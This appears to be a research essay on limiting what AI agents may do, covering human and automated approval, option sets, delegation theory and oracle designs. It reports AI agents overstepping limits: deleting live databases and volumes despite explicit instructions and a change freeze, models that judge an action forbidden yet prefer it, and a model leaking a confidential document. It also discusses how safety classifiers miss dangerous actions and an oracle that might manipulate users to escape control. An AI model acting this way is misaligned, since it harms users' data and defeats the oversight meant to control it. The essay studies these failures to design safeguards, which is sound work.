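Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data. It also quotes Railway's explanation that a person who deleted a volume through the website had 48 hours to undo it, while the same request from a program took effect without that delay. Railway has since applied the delay to requests from programs too.

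Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete volumes. Approving a list of actions in advance would not have helped him, because the agent could do much more than he thought he was approving. He emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, and it may not describe what led to the action. The confession is better evidence that the agent had instructions against destructive commands and that these did not stop it.

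Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The case also suggests that telling an agent to wait for approval does not ensure that it will, if it can act without approval.

These accounts show how review can fail but not how often, because they come from people who had just suffered a loss. People rarely write about the commands they stopped in time.

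### Can software do the reviewing?

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to software. It introduced "auto mode" in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and began making it the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August. The agent can freely read files and edit those in its own project, but a second model, the classifier, checks riskier actions before they run.

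The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway its decision, or the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, it can lack relevant facts. If an agent asks to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

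The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to lean towards blocking, first gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags the action, the classifier considers the action again and reasons at length. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between 9% and 30%.

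In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to a person.

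Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have picked manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who was checking every action carefully.

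Independent results are less encouraging. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested automated reviewers of agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each reviewer saw the user's instruction, the screen and a proposed action, and labelled the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, agreed with human annotators on 79.9% of the 324 actions, followed by GPT 5.1 with 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 60.2%. All three models are now old.

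Gemini's accuracy was much lower on some tasks than its average suggests. It correctly labelled all 49 actions from unmodified tasks, but only 50% of the 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers had changed the surroundings so that an obvious shortcut would do damage. In one of these tasks, the user wanted to clear their YouTube history, but the browser also contained other history that the agent should have left alone. A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 53% on the 58 actions, because the annotators had labelled 31 of them as allowed.

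The researchers then had an agent carry out 45 such tasks from start to finish.

| | No reviewer | With Gemini as reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Completed, but with damage | 37.8% | 33.3% |
| Stopped after repeated blocks | (no reviewer) | 4.4% |

The reviewer turned one damaging run into a safe one and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had gone well without it. In the test on single actions, Gemini had recognised about 69% of the unsafe ones. At that rate, it should have prevented about 12 of the 17 damaging runs, but it prevented only two. Some damaging runs may have contained no single action that looked wrong. The same features of the situation also seem to have misled both the agent and the reviewer. If so, multiplying their separate error rates greatly underestimates the number of damaging runs.

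Anthropic's classifier did far better, but it reviewed typed commands, whose effects are easier to recognize than those of clicks. Its 89% score also came from clearly dangerous commands. A reviewer's score on obvious dangers is a poor guide to how it will handle an action that is harmful only because of what else is on the screen.

Having the agent review itself would require even fewer resources, but *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that this works. The study tested three open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters on workplace scenarios in which an action was possible but against the rules. In one version the model judged the action by answering ALLOW or BLOCK, and in the other it chose its next action from several candidates. All three models sometimes answered BLOCK but preferred the blocked action when choosing what to do next.

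One possible explanation is that the model loses the information about danger when it switches from judging to acting. To test this, the researchers trained a simple detector to read the safety judgment from the model's internal activity, then applied it unchanged while the model was choosing an action. The information was still there, since the detector's best scores were between 0.76 and 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

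The researchers next altered the model's internal activity directly, pushing it in the direction that made the model more likely to answer BLOCK. This changed the model's preference between actions only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an equally strong push in a direction chosen to change that preference. The result was similar when the judgment and the choice came one after the other in a single text. This fits the case of GPT-5.4, which noted that a document was confidential and then produced its contents.

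The study measured which action the models rated as more likely, not what they did in a working system, and larger models may differ. One model, Mistral, was an exception. Changing its written verdict from ALLOW to BLOCK strongly shifted its later choice, so a written verdict may affect the choice even if the internal activity behind it does not. A separate reviewer avoids most of this problem because ordinary software enforces its verdict, whatever the agent prefers.

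### When the computer proposes first

A reviewer, whether a person or a program, normally sees a proposal only after the agent has settled on it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how much that order matters to people. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to change an aircraft's route in response to bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

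- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map one leg at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival times.
- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- In the automatic version, the computer proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem. The pilot could still request or draw others.

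All the pilots worked on the same four flights. The program treated weather forecasts as certain, so on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio it proposed a poor eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. A western route was better.

| | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight from Portland: took the computer's route | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
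| Flight from Portland: worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Flight to San Antonio: took the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Flight to San Antonio: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The rise from one pilot to four is weak evidence at best, because with groups of ten, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The evidence for a difference on the Portland flight is much stronger (p < 0.004), but the computer's route there was reasonable, and most pilots who drew their own kept farther from the storm.

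Recordings of the pilots thinking aloud helped explain the difference. To draw a route leg by leg, a pilot had to zoom in on the map. The close-up showed how near one leg came to the storm, which made the pilot wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, saw that it avoided the bad weather, and accepted it. Drawing a route involved checking it closely, which pilots given a finished route would have had to do as an extra step.

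Sketching had drawbacks too. On another flight, four of the ten sketching pilots chose a southern route that took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel, and three pilots in that group had never looked at the winds. One sketching pilot chose a route to San Antonio that used 24% more fuel than the western one. The sketching pilot who took the poor eastern route found it without help from the computer.

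Smith et al. (1997) later extended the work to 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground, in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*. They concluded that an early suggestion from the computer can affect both how people assess a situation and how they evaluate the alternatives. If so, having an expert approve the computer's proposal gives less protection than the expert's unaided skill would suggest.

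### Alternatives the reviewer never sees

Some critics of human approval go further and argue that a reviewer can't exercise judgment at all if the system has already discarded the alternatives. The agent may have considered five ways to free up disk space, but the person sees only "delete these files?" and can answer yes or no. On this view, the problem is the missing options rather than too much trust in the machine, since even a perfectly sceptical reviewer can't choose an option the system never showed.

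The pilots' behaviour supports part of this. On the Portland flight, none of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer worked out one on the other side of the storm, though four of the ten sketching pilots did. The 20 were free to look for one, but apparently saw no reason to once they had a complete and plausible proposal.

On the flight to San Antonio, however, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out other kinds of route, and four of the ten still took the poor one, so at least three of those four must have examined an alternative in detail. Several pilots judged the alternatives more strictly than the computer's first suggestion. They rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, saw no other good choice, and fell back on the suggestion without examining it as closely. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western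 route.

Hidden alternatives don't explain Grigorev's mistake either. He lacked a fact about the state file, but he knew the agent could delete the duplicates one by one, because it had been doing so and it mentioned that method when it proposed the destructive command.

The argument is strongest where the reviewer can't add an option, as with a prompt that offers only "approve" and "deny". Denying a bad action prevents its harm, but the reviewer then depends on the agent to propose something better. The argument is weaker where the reviewer knows the subject and has the means to work out an alternative, as the pilots did. Plan approval falls in between, since a user who rejects a plan can usually say what they want instead.

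A fixed list also leaves out alternatives, but a reviewer can at least read the whole list before release and ask what is missing, although the fault-tree experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing omissions. With open-ended generation, the reviewer may have no list of alternatives to inspect, because the agent may not record the ones it considered, or may not consider any.

Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They also warn that pilots might fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one that the computer failed to find.

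## How large should the option set be?

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues tested this by having 1,600 people play a firefighting game with more or fewer actions to choose from. The game showed a forest as a grid of 100 tiles, some on fire. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread from the remaining burning tiles to adjacent healthy ones. The player's score was the number of healthy tiles left at the end.

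An AI agent that had practised on 150,000 games rated each burning tile by how much forest the player could expect to save by putting it out. The software rescaled these ratings so that the best action scored 1 and the worst 0. An action stayed available only if its score was within a distance ε of the best:

score ≥ 1 − ε.

With ε at 0, the player had almost no choice but the AI's favourite. With ε at 1, every burning tile was available. (The software also gave all actions except the best a small random boost, so that a slight change in ε would have only a slight effect.)

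Suppose five burning tiles score 1, 0.96, 0.92, 0.5 and 0. At ε = 0.1, the player can choose among the first three. If the scores were 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0, the same setting would leave only one. The list is short when the AI rates one action far above the rest, and longer when it rates several almost equally.

People did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12. Their results were 29.65% better than those of people who could choose any burning tile, and 2.31% better than those of the AI playing alone. The measure counts tiles lost to fire, so the percentages are roughly reductions in losses. If so, the AI alone would have lost about 28% fewer tiles than unaided players, and letting a person choose from its shortlist would have added less than two percentage points to that reduction.

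We should expect some gain anyway, because settings of 0 and 1 roughly reproduce the AI and the unaided player, so the best setting could hardly do worse than either. But the gain is still notable because people who played much worse than the AI improved on it. They may have done so by choosing well among near ties, where the AI's ranking is least reliable.

The researchers describe the task as a toy game. It has a finite list of actions, so the method would need changes before it could handle a continuous choice such as a drug dose. They also used the same ε at every step, although some situations may call for more freedom than others. Because the scores are rescaled, the best action scores 1 even when every action is nearly hopeless, so the rule can never show that the player should abstain.

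The wildfire result is only indirect evidence about how many options an AI agent should have, because in this game the AI narrowed the list and a person chose from it, whereas an action mask narrows the choices of an AI. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) notes that earlier research on such lists left the final decision to a human, and the paper reverses those roles.

### Choosing a length to reach a given coverage

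A designer can also set a coverage target and have the software calculate the length of each list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this with 2,751 people who sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat or bottle. People alone were right 76.0% of the time, and an image classifier alone was right 84.8%.

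Their method, conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. The classifier looks at 120 pictures with known answers and gives each category a probability.
2. For each picture, the software subtracts the probability of the right category from 1. A high result means that the right answer surprised the classifier.
3. The software sorts the 120 results. For 90% coverage, it takes the 109th smallest as its threshold.
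4. For a new picture, the software lists every category whose own result is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, every category with a probability of at least 15% gets onto the list.

Coverage will average close to 90% as long as the new pictures resemble the 120, but it may be far lower on the hardest pictures.

The figures for people and the classifier show why a medium-sized list can be best. People would be right 84.8% of the time with a list of only the classifier's first choice, and 76.0% of the time with a list of all 16 categories. Suppose, for illustration, that a list of three contained the right answer 96% of the time and people then picked it 93% of the time. They would be right in 0.96 × 0.93, or 89%, of cases. In the study, people did pick the right category more often from shorter lists that contained it, except when the pictures were very easy.

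The researchers compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the list, with a lenient one, in which they could also select "Other" and then pick any category. People were more accurate with the strict version at every setting that gave competitive results, even though the lenient version let them correct the software's omissions.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that, in the lenient version, people found a right answer outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was on the list. This comparison isn't conclusive, because some of those wrong answers were probably on the list, so people could also have chosen them under the strict version. The overall difference in accuracy is better evidence.

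It also matters that these people were worse at the task than the classifier. An exit option should be more useful to someone who has information the software lacks, such as a doctor who has examined the patient.

A strict list needs much higher coverage than the list of diagnoses in the Berlin experiment, where students could write in their own. If coverage in the picture task fell below 76%, a strict list would certainly make the average person less accurate.

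A list of options can raise average accuracy and still cause some people to fail who would have succeeded alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. If a list omits the right answer in 5% of cases, and people would have got 76% of those right unaided, the list causes this harm in 3.8% of all cases. The true share would probably be lower, since pictures that confuse a classifier tend to confuse people too. Their method lets a designer cap this harm, but they found a trade-off between reducing it and raising accuracy.

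### What happens when people have only one option?

In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten videos that ended in an emergency, such as strong wind or a failing propeller, and had seven seconds after each to choose an action. The software always showed six actions but let people select from one, two, four or all six of them, greying out any others.

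People with one available action made the most accurate decisions and made them fastest. This was almost inevitable, because the software never greyed out the right action. (In the tenth emergency no action worked, and the researchers left it out of the accuracy figures.)

Overall, accuracy did not differ to a statistically significant degree between people with two, four and six actions. The researchers' more detailed model suggests that people with six were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two in the first round, and that this gap had almost disappeared by the ninth. Even people with two were right only about half the time at first, about what guessing would achieve. A longer list may therefore reduce accuracy mainly while people are still learning the task.

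Having one action made people feel less autonomous than having two, four or six. People with one action also rated the work as less meaningful than people with two or six did, and both differences grew over the ten rounds. Motivation did not differ significantly, but the session lasted only about 40 minutes. Someone who does this job every day might respond more strongly.

Among people who had at least two actions to choose from, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate, by about five percentage points for each point on a seven-point scale. Feeling autonomous may have improved their accuracy, or success may have made them feel more in control, since they learned after each decision whether the drone had crashed.

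Faas and colleagues suggest that a system could rule out ineffective actions without making people feel powerless, as long as it leaves them some choice. They also recognize that a designer could abuse this by offering choices that make no practical difference. For example, a second option that is never right would preserve a reviewer's sense of autonomy without improving safety.

### How much freedom should a biased agent have?

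An AI agent may aim for something slightly different from what its user wants. Economists study a similar problem, called delegation, in which a principal, such as an employer, lets a better-informed agent choose an action and controls only which actions are available. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) notes that histories of the theory often begin with Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis. Melumad and Shibano (1991) and Alonso and Matouschek (2008) developed the theory further.

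Suppose a company's AI agent decides how much compensation to pay for late deliveries. The right amount lies between £0 and £100 and depends on facts only the agent has seen. Call the right amount θ, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose every value is equally likely. The agent aims for θ + *b*, perhaps because its training rewarded it for satisfied customers. The company's loss is the square of the error, so paying £20 too much is four times as bad as paying £10 too much.

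With full freedom, the agent always overpays by *b*, so the loss is *b*². If the company allows only one payment, the best choice is £50, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, regardless of the agent's preferences.

The best rule for a bias of up to 0.5 is a cap at 1 − *b*. With *b* = 0.1, the agent can pay anything up to £90. When the right amount is below £80, the agent overpays by £10, as before. When the right amount is between £80 and £100, it pays £90, which is the average of the right amounts in that range. With a higher cap, it would overpay on average in these cases, and with a lower one it would underpay.

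The cap leaves the agent free in a share 1 − 2*b* of cases, each with a loss of *b*². The remaining cases add 2*b*³/3, so the average loss is

*b*²(1 − 2*b*) + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias *b* | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best cap | Loss with one fixed action | Cases in which the cap leaves the agent free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 0.083 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 | 60% |
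| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0% |

The better aligned an agent is, the more freedom it should have. With a bias of 0.1, the best cap is only slightly better than full freedom, while a single fixed payment would produce almost ten times the loss of the cap. With a bias of 0.4, full freedom is about twice as bad as a fixed payment, and even the best cap is only 10% better than a fixed one. Once the bias reaches 0.5, the agent's knowledge is useless to the company, because the agent would always pay as much as it could.

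That last conclusion changes if the agent makes several decisions. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) considers two decisions together and finds that a shared budget is best when the bias is large. Suppose the compensation agent handles two customers and may divide £100 between them in any way. It is biased toward overpaying both, but the fixed total prevents that, so it gives more to the customer with the better claim. With a bias of 0.5 or more, two fixed payments of £50 give the company a total loss of 0.167, and the shared budget halves this to 0.083. A designer who limits each action separately would miss this gain.

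### When a larger set is worse

The compensation agent always errs in the same direction, so the company only needs to remove the highest payments. According to *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022), Alonso and Matouschek found a condition under which the best set is empty, a single action or an unbroken range. The compensation example meets this condition. Other biases require a gap in the middle of the set, and *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) gives conditions under which the best set is two separate ranges.

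Suppose an agent rates the urgency of patients' messages from 0 to 1, and is so cautious about extremes that all its ratings fall between 0.45 and 0.55. It rates more urgent messages slightly higher, giving a message of true urgency θ a rating of 0.5 + 0.1(θ − 0.5). The table gives the average loss for several option sets.

| Ratings the agent may give | What it does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
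| Any number | Stays between 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.068 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | Gives 0.75 to the more urgent half | 0.021 |
| 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 | Always gives 0.5 | 0.083 |

Two options work better than unlimited freedom because the agent must reveal which half the message belongs to. Adding a third option quadruples the loss, even though the original two are still available. The right size therefore depends on how the agent will use each added option.

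### What delegation theory leaves out

The compensation example assumes that the company knows the size and direction of the agent's bias. A designer rarely knows this about a language model, and the bias may vary with the kind of request. A cap of £90 is a poor safeguard if the agent's bias is really 0.4.

Recent work relaxes some of the other assumptions. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who doesn't know how likely each situation is, and finds when it is best to draw the cap at random. *Random Cap* (2026) derives a similar rule for a principal who is unsure what the agent knows. Its proof relies on squared loss and a constant bias, and if the bias varies, the principal may need to randomise a lower limit as well. A company that set its maximum compensation at random would have trouble explaining this to customers.

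Squared loss also understates some dangers. It treats a large overpayment as a bigger version of a small one, but deleting a company's only database is a different kind of mistake. If one action could do irreparable damage, a designer may want to remove it even from an agent with almost no bias.

The standard model also assumes that the agent always identifies the action it likes best. Real models choose unsuitable tools because a request happens to fit the tools' parameters, which is a mistake rather than a difference in goals. Good goals are therefore not enough reason to give an agent more freedom if it is incompetent.

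For open-ended generation, the most serious limitation is the assumption that the principal knows every possible action in advance. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* studies a case closer to an agent that composes its own plans. The agent searches for options, and the principal sets the conditions they must meet. For example, a company could accept any delivery plan that costs less than £500 and uses approved carriers, without listing the plans.

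The paper also describes related work in which a principal must find the best set of actions to allow an agent. Finding the exact best set is computationally hard in general, but under one condition on the agent's bias, a simple threshold rule achieves at least half of the best possible result.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An agent that composes its own plans can consider far more of them than a designer could list, and it will typically pick the one it rates highest. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that an agent choosing this way will on average overestimate the value of its choice, even if its individual estimates are unbiased.

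Suppose *n* plans are all equally good, and the agent's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of σ. The errors average zero, but the plan with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose error was large and positive. The average overstatement is 0.85σ for three plans, 1.54σ for ten and about 2.5σ for 100. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the general formula. With σ = 1, it is

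∫ *x* · *n* · *F*(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ · *f*(*x*) d*x*,

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that one error is below *x*, and *f*(*x*) is its density.

The curse applies even when the plans aren't equally good. Call the plan with the highest estimate A and the plan with the highest true value B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's. A's estimate must therefore exceed its true value by at least as much as B's does, and B's excess is zero on average.

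The average overstatement is largest when the plans are equally good. For three plans, it falls from 0.85σ when their true values are equal to 0.54σ when they differ by steps of σ, and to 0.21σ with steps of 2σ. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22σ and 0.05σ for the two unequal cases because of an error in a simulation. In their 2007 correction, they wrote that the curse is substantially larger, and fades more slowly, than their paper had suggested.

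The problem is smaller when the estimates share errors. If an agent overestimates every plan by the same amount, for instance because it misjudges the budget, the error doesn't affect which plan it picks. An agent that rates 100 variations on one idea probably makes many such errors, so 2.5σ may be too high for it. Its estimates are still off by the shared error, which could be large.

When plans differ in quality, a longer list usually contains better ones. The curse is sometimes a reason to distrust a long list, but it doesn't make the list itself worse. The next table assumes that the plans' true values and the errors in the agent's estimates both vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.

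| Number of plans | Average estimate for the chosen plan | Its average true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The agent does better with 1,000 plans than with ten, but its disappointment also doubles. The added disappointment matters most when the agent has to decide whether to act at all. Suppose every plan is worth nothing, and the agent acts if its best estimate is above 2. It acts by mistake 2.3% of the time with one plan, 21% with ten, and 90% with 100. This may help explain why GPT-5.2 became less likely to reject every diagnosis when the list of wrong ones grew longer.

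Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat estimates with some scepticism and combine them with what the decision-maker expected beforehand. If plans are worth zero on average, the agent should multiply each estimate by

variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors).

In the table, this factor is 1/2, and multiplying each average estimate by it gives the correct value. The adjustment can also change which plan the agent picks. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.25, while a new one has an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 4. The factors are 0.8 and 0.2, so the adjusted values are 0.64 and 0.4, and the agent picks the familiar plan. Without the adjustment, an agent that composes unusual plans will tend to favour those it understands least.

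Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities are supposed to come from. A company may have records of how well its agent estimates the value of routine refunds, but it has none for a plan that nobody has tried.

The wildfire study may contain a small example of the curse. Straitouri and colleagues tried dozens of values of ε, then measured the gain at the best ones on the same games they had used to choose them. The 2.31% advantage over the AI is therefore probably a slight overestimate.

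The model leaves out rare, severe flaws, which matter more for safety than ordinary errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden defect that makes it look so good that the agent picks it whenever it is an option. An agent that considers ten plans will choose a defective one about 1% of the time. With 100 plans, this rises to about 10%, and with 1,000, to 63%. Adjusting for ordinary errors would not remove this danger, because the defective plan's estimate is too high by much more than the adjustment would correct.

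### How much can an AI say with *k* options?

An AI can also do harm by influencing the people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They deliberately assume a worst case in which the oracle is far more intelligent than its users, would get the greatest possible reward by escaping their control, and could write at least one thing that would persuade or trick them into releasing it.

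A low-bandwidth oracle can answer only from a list that its designer believes to be safe. At the extreme, the list contains just "yes" and "no". With *k* options, an answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits of information, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer. A list of 32 options allows five bits, and a list of 1,024 allows ten. In contrast, 100 tokens of free text from a vocabulary of 50,000 could carry up to about 1,560 bits.

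Measured in bits, even a very long list is restrictive. A million options allow only about 20 bits, less than three characters of computer text. Such a list would still be hard to use safely, because nobody could check a million answers. To avoid checking every answer, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones, but nobody knows how short a dangerous message could be.

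The limit applies to one answer at a time. Twenty yes-or-no answers also carry 20 bits, and answers that are safe separately may be dangerous in combination, just as harmless tool calls can together cause a leak. The researchers therefore want the oracle's reward to depend only on its next answer, so that it has no reason to spread a message over several answers.

Using several oracles can bring back the risk of a large option set. Suppose a designer trusts messages of up to five bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. One oracle could supply the first five bits and another the rest. Under the researchers' assumptions, this is safe if the designer can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If the designer can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could contribute half of a dangerous message.

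An oracle's answer can change the facts it describes, even when the oracle chooses from a short list. If it predicts which share will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction come true. This design is best suited to questions whose right answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a counterfactual oracle, which doesn't need a short list of possible answers. Occasionally, at random, nobody sees its answer, and an automatic system later rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people see the answer, the oracle gets no reward, so it can't gain by manipulating them. This allows much longer answers, but only to questions that a program can eventually check, such as what a company's share price will be in three months.

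The number of bits in an oracle's answer limits how much it can communicate, but doesn't measure what is at stake. A single wrong "yes" can result in a patient getting a drug he is allergic to.

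## Can one design keep the benefits of both?

Designers can combine a fixed list with open-ended generation in at least five ways. They can make the system ask for help when it is unsure, hold back a machine's suggestions until a person has formed a view, let an agent propose anything but carry out very little, require more permission for actions that are harder to undo, or add entries to the list as gaps appear. Each keeps some of both designs' benefits, but none alone makes the refund agent both safe and useful.

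### Asking for help when several options remain

An exit option helps little if the model seldom chooses it, and models often pick a wrong option when none is right. Software can instead use the model's probabilities to determine when to ask a person. Conformal prediction, which set the length of the lists in the picture-sorting study, can supply the cut-off.

Suppose the payment company calibrates its software on past requests for 90% coverage, and the resulting threshold keeps every option with a probability of at least 20%. The agent acts if one usable option remains. It asks a colleague if several remain, or if only "not listed here" remains.

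| Request | Transfer funds | Answer without a tool | Not listed here | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a supplier | 94% | 4% | 2% | Transfers the money |
| Refund, model unsure | 58% | 9% | 33% | Asks a colleague |
| Refund, model overconfident | 91% | 3% | 6% | Makes a wrong transfer |

An overconfident model could easily treat refund requests as transfers, because they fit the transfer tool's parameters so well. The coverage target doesn't rule this out, because it is an average over all requests. If refunds make up 5% of requests, the agent could mishandle every one and still be right 95% of the time.

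*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth entry, "an option not listed here". The model gives each entry a probability, and the planner keeps those that pass a threshold set by conformal prediction from 400 labelled examples. If someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, the steps for both bowls may remain, so the robot asks which one to use. If the right step is not listed, the person supplies it.

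KnowNo has no fixed option set, because the model writes a new list each time. For tasks with several steps, the researchers calibrated on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step in the task, so that the target applied to the whole plan.

| | Sorting food on a table | Working in an office kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Right plan, with help | 76% | 87% |
| Right plan, without help | 41% | 62% |
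| Task completed, with help | 74% | 76% |
| Trials in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |

The plans met their targets, but the robot needed help in most trials. In the kitchen it completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan but not whether the robot can carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, which is doubtful for someone who answers hundreds of questions a day.

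The language models in these experiments are now old, but GPT-3.5's results still illustrate how a poor model can meet any target if it asks for help often enough. It tended to favour the options labelled D and E whatever they contained, and E was "not listed here". It still reached 87% success in the kitchen planning test, but only by asking for help in 86% of cases.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) trained a small language model to leave fewer options open while it directed a simulated robot on a grid. With a 95% target, it asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training, and both versions completed 98.7% of their missions. The share of missions that needed no help rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. But this planner chooses from six fixed moves and has no "not listed" entry, so if the right move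 is not among those that remain, it can only halt. *CovNav* (2026) uses a conformal trigger to start slower reasoning by the model instead of asking a person. This saves people's time, but it wouldn't help the refund agent when the tool it needs is missing.

### Should people see the suggestions first or last?

The experiments on timing give less support than one might expect to the idea that asking doctors to form their own view before they see a machine's suggestions protects against automation bias.

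In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) had 297 family doctors diagnose nine simulated patients. In every case, a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions. Another group gave a diagnosis first and then saw the possibilities that their questions had not ruled out. Accuracy was 69% with the early list, 65% with the late list and 63% with no list. Only the early list was significantly better than no list, and it produced about one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The researchers did not report a direct test of the early list against the late one, so the four-point difference is less certain.

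Showing doctors the list early may help because their first ideas determine which questions they ask. If the list appears late, they may already have gathered mostly evidence about a favourite diagnosis, and those who feel sure may never look at it. Kostopoulou and colleagues cite a trial of Isabel, a diagnostic program, in which junior doctors treating children sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time.

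Early suggestions also helped in a more realistic trial, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017). In a mock surgery, 34 doctors saw actors playing patients, and the list appeared as soon as the doctor entered the reason for the visit. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, with no significant increase in tests or consultation time. But no group received the list late, so we can't tell from this trial whether the timing mattered.

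Two other experiments found no clear difference. Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021), in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, tested Isabel with 67 medical students, 62 doctors in training and 61 in practice. Isabel increased the number of diagnoses people considered and their chance of being right, whether they used it early or late. The researchers had expected it to help most when used early, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Enhancing Clinicians’ diagnostic Hypotheses with Electronic Differential Diagnosis support*.

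Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared having the AI go before the doctor with having it go after. They used a version of GPT-4 that also commented on where it and the doctor disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% without it. The three-point gap could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher when the AI went first than when it went second.

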